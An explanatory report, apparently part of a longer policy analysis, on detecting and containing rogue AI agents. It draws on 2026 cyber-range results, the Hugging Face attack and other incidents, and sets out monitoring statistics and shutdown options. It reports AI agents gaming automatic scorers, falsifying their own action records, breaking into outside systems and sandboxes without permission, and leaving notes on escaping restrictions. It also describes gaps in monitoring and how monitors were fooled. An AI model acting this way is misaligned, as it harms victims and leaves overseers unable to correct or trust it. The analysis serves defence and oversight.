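AISI tests how well AI models can attack computer networks by giving them cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a goal to reach. The results changed quickly during 2026:

| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
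| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, a hardened company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautioned that the network had no active defenders and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the first success on Cooling Tower, by an updated version of a model that had failed the test in April.

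Zero Energy was a harder test, with much stronger security and no deliberate weaknesses. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

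The attack was easier because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in its configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

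In September, before AISI published its result, the security company Irregular reached a more reassuring conclusion about the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two tests used different targets, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but "hardened" clearly covers targets of widely varying difficulty.

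Zero Energy kept out GPT-5.6 Sol but failed every time against the newer models, so defenders can't harden a network once and leave it. The result is only weak evidence against Vermeer and Heitzenrater, though, because a company network depends on a lot of complicated software, and no law of mathematics or physics guarantees that the software has no flaws.

Even a network that eventually fails can give defenders time to respond if someone is monitoring it. A security team that noticed the intruder in the first hour of a fifteen-hour attack would have plenty of time. But at the median detection time of ten days that Air and colleagues cite, the attack would have been over for more than nine days before anyone knew about it.

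The ability to find flaws also helps defenders, who can search their own software first. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* covers a speech in which Britain's security minister said Mythos had found critical flaws that human experts and automatic tools had missed for more than two decades. Anthropic delayed the model's public release and set up Project Glasswing to give large technology companies a head start on repairs. In two British government pilots, AI helped staff find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI used its staff and several models to search a test copy of its own research platform. In two weeks they found real faults, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

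The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that agents produce possible flaws far faster than people can check them. If agents reported 100 a week and staff could check 40, 600 would be waiting after ten weeks. Once someone has confirmed a flaw and written a repair, every owner of the software still has to install it. Until they do, the repair may help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version.

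The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which many will struggle to do. The energy industry still uses old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, and older industrial equipment can be difficult to patch at all, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC advises owners to replace or take offline any internet-facing systems they cannot scan, patch or monitor.

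Owners have limited time to make these repairs because public models are not far behind private ones. AISI estimated that the best model with public weights in June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading private models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. Haigh expects public models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A rogue agent could then use such a model without stealing it. Early access to a new private model gives defenders a head start of perhaps half a year, which is too short for an owner who takes a year to install repairs.

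### Switches, robots and DNA orders

Physical controls, such as Gruetzemacher's shutdown switch for power stations, can still work after an attacker has taken over the software. He would also require two people to authenticate themselves physically before a plant restarts, so that a rogue AI could not turn the power back on by itself.

The number of people who should have to approve an action depends on whether the plant is starting or stopping. Suppose three people hold keys, and each independently has a 10% chance of being unreachable and a 20% chance of being persuaded by an AI. If all three keys are required, the AI has a 0.8% chance of persuading enough keyholders, but the plant can reach all three only 73% of the time. If any two keys are enough, the plant can act 97% of the time, but the AI's chance rises to 10%. The strict rule makes sense for a restart, which can usually wait. An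 emergency shutdown needs faster approval, but if approval is too easy, an AI could cause a blackout by convincing the staff of a false emergency.

The cryptographic authorisation that Gruetzemacher proposes for robots could be a signed message from a control centre that expires at a set time. A chip in the robot would check the signature, which the robot cannot forge, and cut power to the motors if no new message arrived before the old one expired. A captured robot could keep working for up to 24 hours if authorisation were renewed daily, or up to one hour if it were renewed hourly. With shorter periods, however, a brief network failure would also stop every robot that had not been captured, so a robot carrying a patient would need a way to stop safely.

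The scheme fails if the rogue AI captures the control centre or steals its signing key. It also does not cover robots without the chip, including all those built before the rule and any from factories that ignore it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his examples have limitations and need much more technical detail, and that many such measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them widely.

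Neither measure would stop an AI that got somebody to make a pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent a release by checking who the customer is and comparing each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms. The comparison is least reliable for a new organism unlike any known one, and a laboratory with its own synthesis machine may not need to place an order. The equipment monitoring that Gruetzemacher recommends could cover such machines, though he is unsure whether recent American proposals on biological risks have enough political support to become policy.

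Screening also depends on nearly every supplier taking part. If 19 companies refuse an agent's order, it can still buy from a 20th that doesn't screen. But the refusals could expose the agent if the companies report suspicious orders to one another or to the authorities.

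## Noticing a rogue system in time

Hardening gives defenders more time, but they can use that time only once somebody notices the rogue system. In 2026 several AI companies learned that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers or misused their websites. These incidents are the best evidence so far on how long detection takes. A few came to light within days, but most of the others took months to become public.

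### Who can notice, and what they can see

A developer can monitor a system most closely while it still runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can read the agent's commands and usually its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the most advanced models of early 2026 had to reason in text to do hard tasks, so monitoring that text was likely to work.

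A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. They would catch a model that has to plan in writing in the same way.

Developers don't monitor everything. METR estimated in October that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Even a perfect monitor would miss the rest. The gaps probably depend on which tools a team uses, in which case an agent could stay unmonitored for its whole run. If they were random, an agent that acted many times would soon be seen.

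Once a model has escaped to rented servers, its developer can no longer watch it. The server company can see who pays for an account, how many chips it uses and how much data it sends, but usually not what the customer's program is for, so a rogue agent may look like any other customer.

Victims see the effects on their own machines and have a strong reason to investigate. But they can't see the planning that came before and may struggle to work out who is responsible.

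A government can combine reports from all these sources and compel companies to answer questions, but it often relies on others to tell it about an incident first. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the Hugging Face case by July 23, two days after OpenAI announced it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out that companies may not report even the incidents they identify.

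Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little validation by independent evaluators. Relying on developers is a serious weakness if a rogue agent runs on a public model, which its developer can't monitor. Only server companies, victims and governments could then notice it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

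Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. An internal research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how many chances the company had to notice:

- **Around May 26:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
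- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **July 5:** A second alarm followed an outage. Responders found that an internal service had been compromised and took it offline. Testing resumed on July 7.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems.
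- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19:** Another alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network.
- **July 20:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably the attackers.

The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in and 23 days before OpenAI made the connection. So the monitoring tools detected something in time, and most of the delay came from working out what the alarms meant and deciding what to do. The people in charge of incident response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. The setting may also have mattered, because the agents were taking a hacking test, where behaviour that looks like an attack is normal and an alarm is easy to explain away. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals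 could have triggered an earlier response, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises.

Hugging Face noticed the attack without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion that week, largely with its own AI, and describes the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system. Investigators later matched Hugging Face's logs with records from a server the agents had used and recovered about 17,600 actions the agents had taken over four and a half days, according to the reconstruction quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A victim with good logs can therefore learn a great deal after an attack, but these agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first foothold to administrator-level access on several groups of servers.

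Neither company had all the evidence. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. Once OpenAI was investigating the July 19 alarm, it made the connection in about a day, but that alarm came from separate activity against OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped after attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the attack.

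Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had already dropped sharply by the morning of July 12, because many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring. Saying that defenders stopped the attack by noticing it would therefore give them too much credit. Other agents continued to cause trouble inside OpenAI until at least July 19.

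The shutdown also took nine days. OpenAI began containing the agents on July 20 and believed by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 it shut down one more version that it had missed. OpenAI could inspect everything on the network where this happened, which would not be true for people pursuing an escaped model.

### Other incidents in 2026

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations, in incidents dating back to April (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). In September the company reported a fourth case of unauthorised access (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Google confirmed the same month that it had had an incident in May.

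An incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, occurred on June 18. OpenAI knew about it in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September 10, 84 days later. Until then, the government had no particular reason to check what had happened.

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes two further cases. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been told to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The research lab Transluce also found signs that AI agents had tried in May and June to hack the Library and Archives Canada website. Transluce saw similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts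 to OpenAI.

| Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | By July 30 | July 30 | Apparently Anthropic |
| Google's incident, May | By September | Confirmed in September | Unclear |
| Attempts to hack a Canadian government website, May 28 and June 9 | By September 28 | September 28 | Apparently Transluce, an outside lab |
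| Medicare portal, June 18 | Known to OpenAI in August | Australian government told September 10 | Apparently OpenAI |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | By Hugging Face the same week; by OpenAI on July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 18 | By October 9 | October 9 | Apparently Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent leaves its sandbox, September 20 | Within minutes, according to a lawsuit | By September 25 | OpenAI |
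| Agents probe Epoch AI's website, October 20 | Apparently the same day | By November 16 | Epoch AI |

Four of these incidents began before the Hugging Face attack but became public only after it, probably because the attack gave companies and researchers a reason to search old records. OpenAI, for example, went back through millions of its models' past runs. If that explanation is right, other incidents may have stayed hidden because nobody had looked for them.

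The Philadelphia case shows that a defence can work without anyone detecting a rogue AI. A spam filter can block a false tip without revealing that an AI wrote it, and the AI could then try elsewhere.

The two fastest discoveries happened in favourable conditions. In October the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to find answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the relevant mathematics test. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account based on reporting by BleepingComputer, says that Epoch AI set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages through it and made 36,411 requests to a test page, or about 200 a minute. Most attackers are harder to notice. Even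 so, Epoch AI could not independently confirm which model the agents were using and had to rely on Trajectory Labs for that information.

The September 20 case happened inside OpenAI, where the company could watch the agent directly. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's attorney general alleged in a November lawsuit that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until people intervened. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, almost all the delay came after detection.

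### METR's study of rogue deployments

Several months before the July attack, METR studied whether agents could run without their developers' knowledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment between February 16 and March 16.

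It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, meaning that they could not hide a sizable deployment from an active investigation or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

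METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or make it look finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The Hugging Face attack fits these findings fairly well. Hundreds of agents worked together for days without permission, which arguably made them a rogue deployment even though OpenAI had started their runs. Investigators found them soon after the investigation began on July 19. But METR's more reassuring conclusion assumes an active investigation, and somebody first has to decide that one is needed. OpenAI's responders had investigated in June and seen part of the problem, but they let the test continue.

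The conclusion also applies only to agents in early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in this pilot. A company could withdraw without public announcement at any point before it approved the release of its information. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details, and METR disclosed these edits only when it considered the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

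METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and it acknowledged that this had affected its judgement. It was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. The most serious weakness still seems to be that companies could leave silently, because a company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to do so.

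METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but does not appear to have published one by mid-November. Its October work was narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

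### The false-alarm problem

Rogue behaviour is rare, which makes it hard to find even with a very accurate monitor. Suppose a company runs agents 10 million times a day and one of those runs is rogue. The monitor always catches the rogue run, but it also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones by mistake. The number of false alarms each day is

9,999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless runs, yet only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the company needs more than 200 people working eight-hour days, and almost none of them will ever see a real case.

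More generally, let p be the share of runs that are rogue, t the chance that the monitor flags a rogue run, and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. The share of alarms that are real is then

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, raising t barely helps, since even a perfect t of 1 gives the result above. The company has to reduce f instead. If it makes the monitor 100 times less likely to flag a harmless run, it gets about 100 false alarms a day, which two or three people could check. But a monitor that flags less will usually also miss more. If it now catches only half of rogue runs, the company has a 50% chance of missing a rogue run when one occurs.

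A second monitor could check the first one's alarms. If it wrongly confirms 1% of them, 100 false alarms remain. As with human guardians, this works only if the monitors make different mistakes, so the company should not build both on the same model.

Rogue agents that cooperate can be much easier to find than one acting alone. Suppose 700 agents join an attack and the monitor flags half of them. These 350 real alarms are still only about 3% of the total. But if they all involve the same shared folder, while the false alarms are spread across thousands of unrelated projects, an analyst who groups alarms by what they have in common could find the attack quickly.

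Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Investigating 20,000 incidents at an hour each would take ten people working full time about a year.

However, a company could pause each flagged run automatically, before anyone checks the alarm, and let a person decide whether to resume it. In the example, this would interrupt about one harmless run in 1,000, which many companies could probably tolerate. An automatic pause might have saved most of the two hours in the September 20 case. But an alarm with a one in 10,000 chance of being real could not justify a more damaging measure, such as disconnecting a hospital's server provider.

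False alarms also make it harder to judge claims about better monitoring. After the July attack, OpenAI tested one of its customer safeguards, a second model that reviews risky actions, on records of the agents' behaviour. In these preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run. This is encouraging, but tests on runs already known to be bad measure only how often the safeguard catches dangerous actions. Its usefulness in June would also have depended on how often it flagged harmless work, especially in hacking tests, where much of the legitimate activity looks dangerous.

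### Systems that try to hide

People eventually noticed these incidents and stopped the agents that were still active. But most of the agents were not trying to survive and made little effort to hide.

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests. The agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. Some did nearly the opposite of what one would expect from a system trying to stay alive. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances or end their runs, because the results would help the other agents.

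An agent trying to survive could use similar tampering against human investigators. CNAS cites one report of something closer to this, in which Reuters said an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's restrictions. It is unclear whether the notes were connected to the Hugging Face attack.

The investigation was difficult even though the agents barely tried to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and roughly $400,000 worth of AI use to help read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no case of it lying to them, but weren't confident they would have caught one. They also couldn't rule out subtler falsifications in the transcripts. Investigators facing a deliberately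 deceptive system would probably have worse records and less reason to trust their tools.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. Agents were still causing conspicuous incidents in October, which is weak evidence against this. But if later systems learn to avoid attention, the number of known incidents could fall while the danger grows.

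The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only the ones somebody caught. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. Both counts exclude any incidents that OpenAI itself missed.

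Developers could estimate how many incidents they have missed with a method similar to one ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Suppose a developer finds 40 incidents in its records. Outside researchers independently search the same records and find 20, of which 10 are also on the developer's list. The developer found half of the outsiders' incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents. That suggests a total of about 80, of which about 30 are on neither list.

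This would require companies to give outsiders much more access, which METR has asked for so that independent researchers can investigate the worst incidents. The method also assumes that all incidents are equally easy to find. A system that hid well would probably be missing from both lists, so the real total could be higher than the estimate.

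## Cutting off compute, money and networks

Containing a rogue AI after it has been detected means taking away something it needs. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. People depend on most of these too, so the measures that reach the most copies of a rogue AI also tend to harm people the most.

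### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures by how much they disrupt critical infrastructure. Class 0 measures affect a single data centre at most. Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure more widely, and Class 2 measures shut down essential services such as electricity. In each class he recommends different measures for adversaries and for accidents:

| Class | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
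|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that need a person's approval |
| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying access to computing, coordinating with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

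The measures for accidents are automatic circuit breakers. A breaker that stops working should leave the systems disconnected. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers mostly unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much damage. He makes a possible exception for incidents that have already weakened people's ability to carry out containment.

Against an adversary, people decide when to take each step and when to reverse it. Gruetzemacher takes this approach from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy. In a nuclear crisis, each step also signals resolve to the enemy. Against a rogue AI, the steps mainly keep the response in proportion and ensure that more harmful measures need approval from more senior officials.

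He suggests moving to a higher class when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the measure itself would cause. This rule could be too slow if officials count only the damage already done. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $10 billion and rogue agents have caused $1 billion of damage so far. If the total doubles every week, a government that waits for the two figures to match will wait more than three weeks. It would do better to compare the cost of the shutdown with the damage it expects if it doesn't act.

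### Stopping an agent inside one company

The narrowest measure is to stop the agent's program and revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems. The company running the agent can do this in seconds without asking anyone, and may lose only the agent's unfinished work.

A victim can revoke credentials too, even before it knows who the attacker is. Hugging Face had replaced some of its credentials before OpenAI contacted it about the attack.

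The developer can also take the whole model out of use. OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the internal prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026). Encryption makes the stored weights useless to anyone without the key, but it would not affect a copy that had already left the company.

Security companies now sell tools for stopping agents. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes one that terminates an agent, keeps it from restarting and cuts off its access to the company's network. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, responded that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". The Hugging Face case supports his point, because OpenAI could have stopped its test in June, but on-call staff saw no need to.

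An agent can survive this measure if it has other, unrevoked credentials. According to OpenAI, one of its agents collected 14 working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 that had been publicly exposed. OpenAI could cancel its own keys but not another company's. Axios reported that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service. Shutting them out everywhere therefore required several organisations to act.

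Stopping an agent does more harm when other businesses rely on the same model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that losing access to a model could disrupt their work overnight. When the AI is part of a larger product, it may also be unclear whether the software vendor or the customer's head of technology should decide to stop it, a question raised in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

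Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to halt them. That ability would be little help against an escaped copy, because it would be running on machines the developer doesn't control.

### Shutting an agent out of the cloud

Cloud companies, which rent out computing, can switch off the machines an escaped copy is using. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these companies to banks, which check who their customers are, keep records and stop illegal transfers. It proposes similar duties for cloud companies that serve AI developers, and gives an AI that behaves like a computer worm as one example of a system to disable.

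A cloud company can limit a suspicious customer's computing while it investigates, turn off a single job, or close the account, so it doesn't have to begin with a complete shutdown.

Heim and colleagues considered closing accounts highly feasible, since cloud companies control their own hardware and already do this. But they concluded that a company could not yet cut off a particular model across all its customers without looking at their code or data. In an outbreak, a cloud company can close a rogue agent's account within minutes once investigators identify it. But if they know only that copies of a certain model are loose, the company has to inspect its customers' work or suspend many innocent customers along with the rogue ones.

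Checking customers' identities before they rent a machine would make it harder for an agent to get started. Heim and colleagues would concentrate these checks on customers who use very large amounts of computing, and suggest that smaller customers could be exempt from AI safety rules. That makes sense for supervising companies that train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, but it would miss most escaped copies. The 10-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs only 128 chips, and the small Qwen model in Palisade's experiment needed one. Checks that covered such small rentals would also cover a great many ordinary customers, and an agent might still get through with a stolen account or by paying a person to open one.

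Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could evade the rules by splitting their work among several cloud companies. This would be even easier for a population of rogue agents, because separate copies of an agent can run anywhere, while training one large model usually requires chips in the same place. If one company closes the agents' accounts three days before another does, the agents have three days to move.

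A coordinated shutdown might avoid this, but the copies it misses can still spread. If it removes a fraction f of the copies and the rest keep doubling every d days, the population returns to its old size after

d × log₂(1/(1 − f))

Removing 90% of the copies sets the population back about 3.3 doublings, or 23 days if it doubles weekly. Removing 99% sets it back about 46 days. Going from 90% to 99% gains as much time as removing the first 90%, although those last copies are probably the hardest to find. The population might also grow more slowly afterwards, because the cloud would remain closed to the agents and other suitable chips would be scarcer.

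The United States began to build part of such a system in 2023, when an executive order called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Cloud companies can still enforce their own terms of service. Heim and colleagues think such a system would have to be international to work, because customers could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight. A rogue agent could also move to those countries.

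A broad cloud shutdown would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to contain and investigate the July attack, according to OpenAI. A shutdown would take such tools away from any company that runs them on rented machines.

### Freezing accounts and payments

An agent that rents its machines has to pay for them. Banks and payment companies can block its transfers under their own fraud rules, or because a court or regulator orders them to. They can do this quickly once they know which accounts to freeze. The main drawback is the harm to customers they suspect by mistake, such as a small business that suddenly can't pay its staff.

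Freezing payments would often take longer to stop an agent than closing its cloud account, because the agent may have paid in advance. In the earlier example, a copy on 128 chips cost about $3,000 to $6,000 a day. With $100,000 of prepaid credit, it could keep running for 17 to 33 days after the freeze. A replicator on one chip would spend $24 to $48 a day, so $1,000 would last three to six weeks. A freeze could stop both from expanding long before it shut them down, since they could no longer pay for more machines.

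Payment records can also help investigators find copies they have missed. If one bank account pays for servers at four companies, all four can search for the same customer. Investigators might want to leave the account open for a few days to see where else the money goes, but this gives the agent time to make more copies.

A freeze does nothing to an agent that runs entirely on stolen machines. An agent could also keep its money in cryptocurrency that no bank holds, or get a human accomplice to pay. Cryptocurrency exchanges could refuse to deal with it, but it would need only one seller willing to accept its money.

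### Splitting networks

Network segmentation means dividing a network into parts and blocking traffic between them. This makes it harder for an agent to spread and for its copies to coordinate. If a company divides 1,000 machines into ten isolated groups of 100, an agent that gets into one machine can reach 99 others instead of 999.

A company can segment its own network on its own authority, and quickly if it has planned the divisions beforehand. A government that wants to segment a country's networks needs internet providers to cooperate, or the legal power to compel them. Unlike closing cloud accounts, segmentation also restricts agents on privately owned machines.

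Cutting network connections does not stop an agent from doing harm on systems it can already access. An agent that has reached the controls of a chemical plant may not need an outside connection to cause an accident. Copies in separate parts of the network can also keep working, and may be able to follow a plan they agreed on before the connections were cut.

Segmentation becomes much more disruptive as it gets wider. A hospital might disconnect its billing system for a day without much trouble, but it would struggle if it could no longer receive test results. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for several days, even in one region, could cause severe shortages because supply chains depend on it. He thinks a partial shutdown could be enough to disrupt a rogue AI, but he expects the AI would probably continue to spread globally.

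### Machines outside the cloud

Privately owned chips and models with public weights leave a large gap in these defences. If a rogue agent runs a public model on someone's own computer, there is no cloud account to close and no developer can switch the model off. The owner might not know the agent is there, or might want it to keep running. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones and laptops, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

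Governments could track advanced chips through sales records and build features into them that report their location. Scher and colleagues' treaty would go further and move all but the smallest clusters into inspected facilities. This might leave little private hardware for a large model to use, but it would not affect devices like the $55 TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment. These controls would therefore be least effective against small, modestly capable replicators.

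In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) think officials would most want to cut the power when a rogue AI system is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware they can identify. They conclude that American officials couldn't lawfully do it fast enough even then.

Backup power is also a physical obstacle. In two recent events, it kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. If officials cut off a whole district to stop a rogue AI, nearby homes might lose power while the AI continued to work, so somebody would have to turn off the backup supply as well. Colgan and colleagues therefore consider cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. If the company refused to act, they think the realistic route would be through the courts.

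### Vermeer's study of last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study by Vermeer (2025), considers what the United States could do if these measures were no longer enough. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and that catastrophe is likely and imminent. It examines three options with global reach that the country might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

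One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion would create sudden voltages in wires below, which can destroy the electronics attached to them. At the pulse's peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre wire would pick up 500 volts, enough to damage small components permanently.

Buildings would weaken the pulse considerably. A windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength by a factor of ten, so the same wire inside would pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry protect less, but still significantly. Large data centres may be particularly well shielded by their materials and design. More powerful bombs wouldn't help much, because the pulse stops getting stronger above a certain explosive yield.

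The strong part of each pulse also covers a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one explosion would exceed 75% of its peak strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. At that rate, covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them.

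The political risks are at least as serious. Without convincing advance warning, other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. The pulses could also destroy power grids and communications that people needed to fight the AI, while some of the AI's machines survived. Vermeer concludes that this may not be viable. He thinks officials would probably do better to cut power to the data centres the AI was using, if they knew which ones those were.

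Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but the internet has very few central points of failure. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing:** The largest network companies could stop telling other networks how to reach them. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of those companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
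- **Domain names:** Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine are based in the United States and the others in allied countries, so this may be the easiest option. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, which few people could do.
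- **Physical connections:** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links, satellites and connections within countries would still remain.

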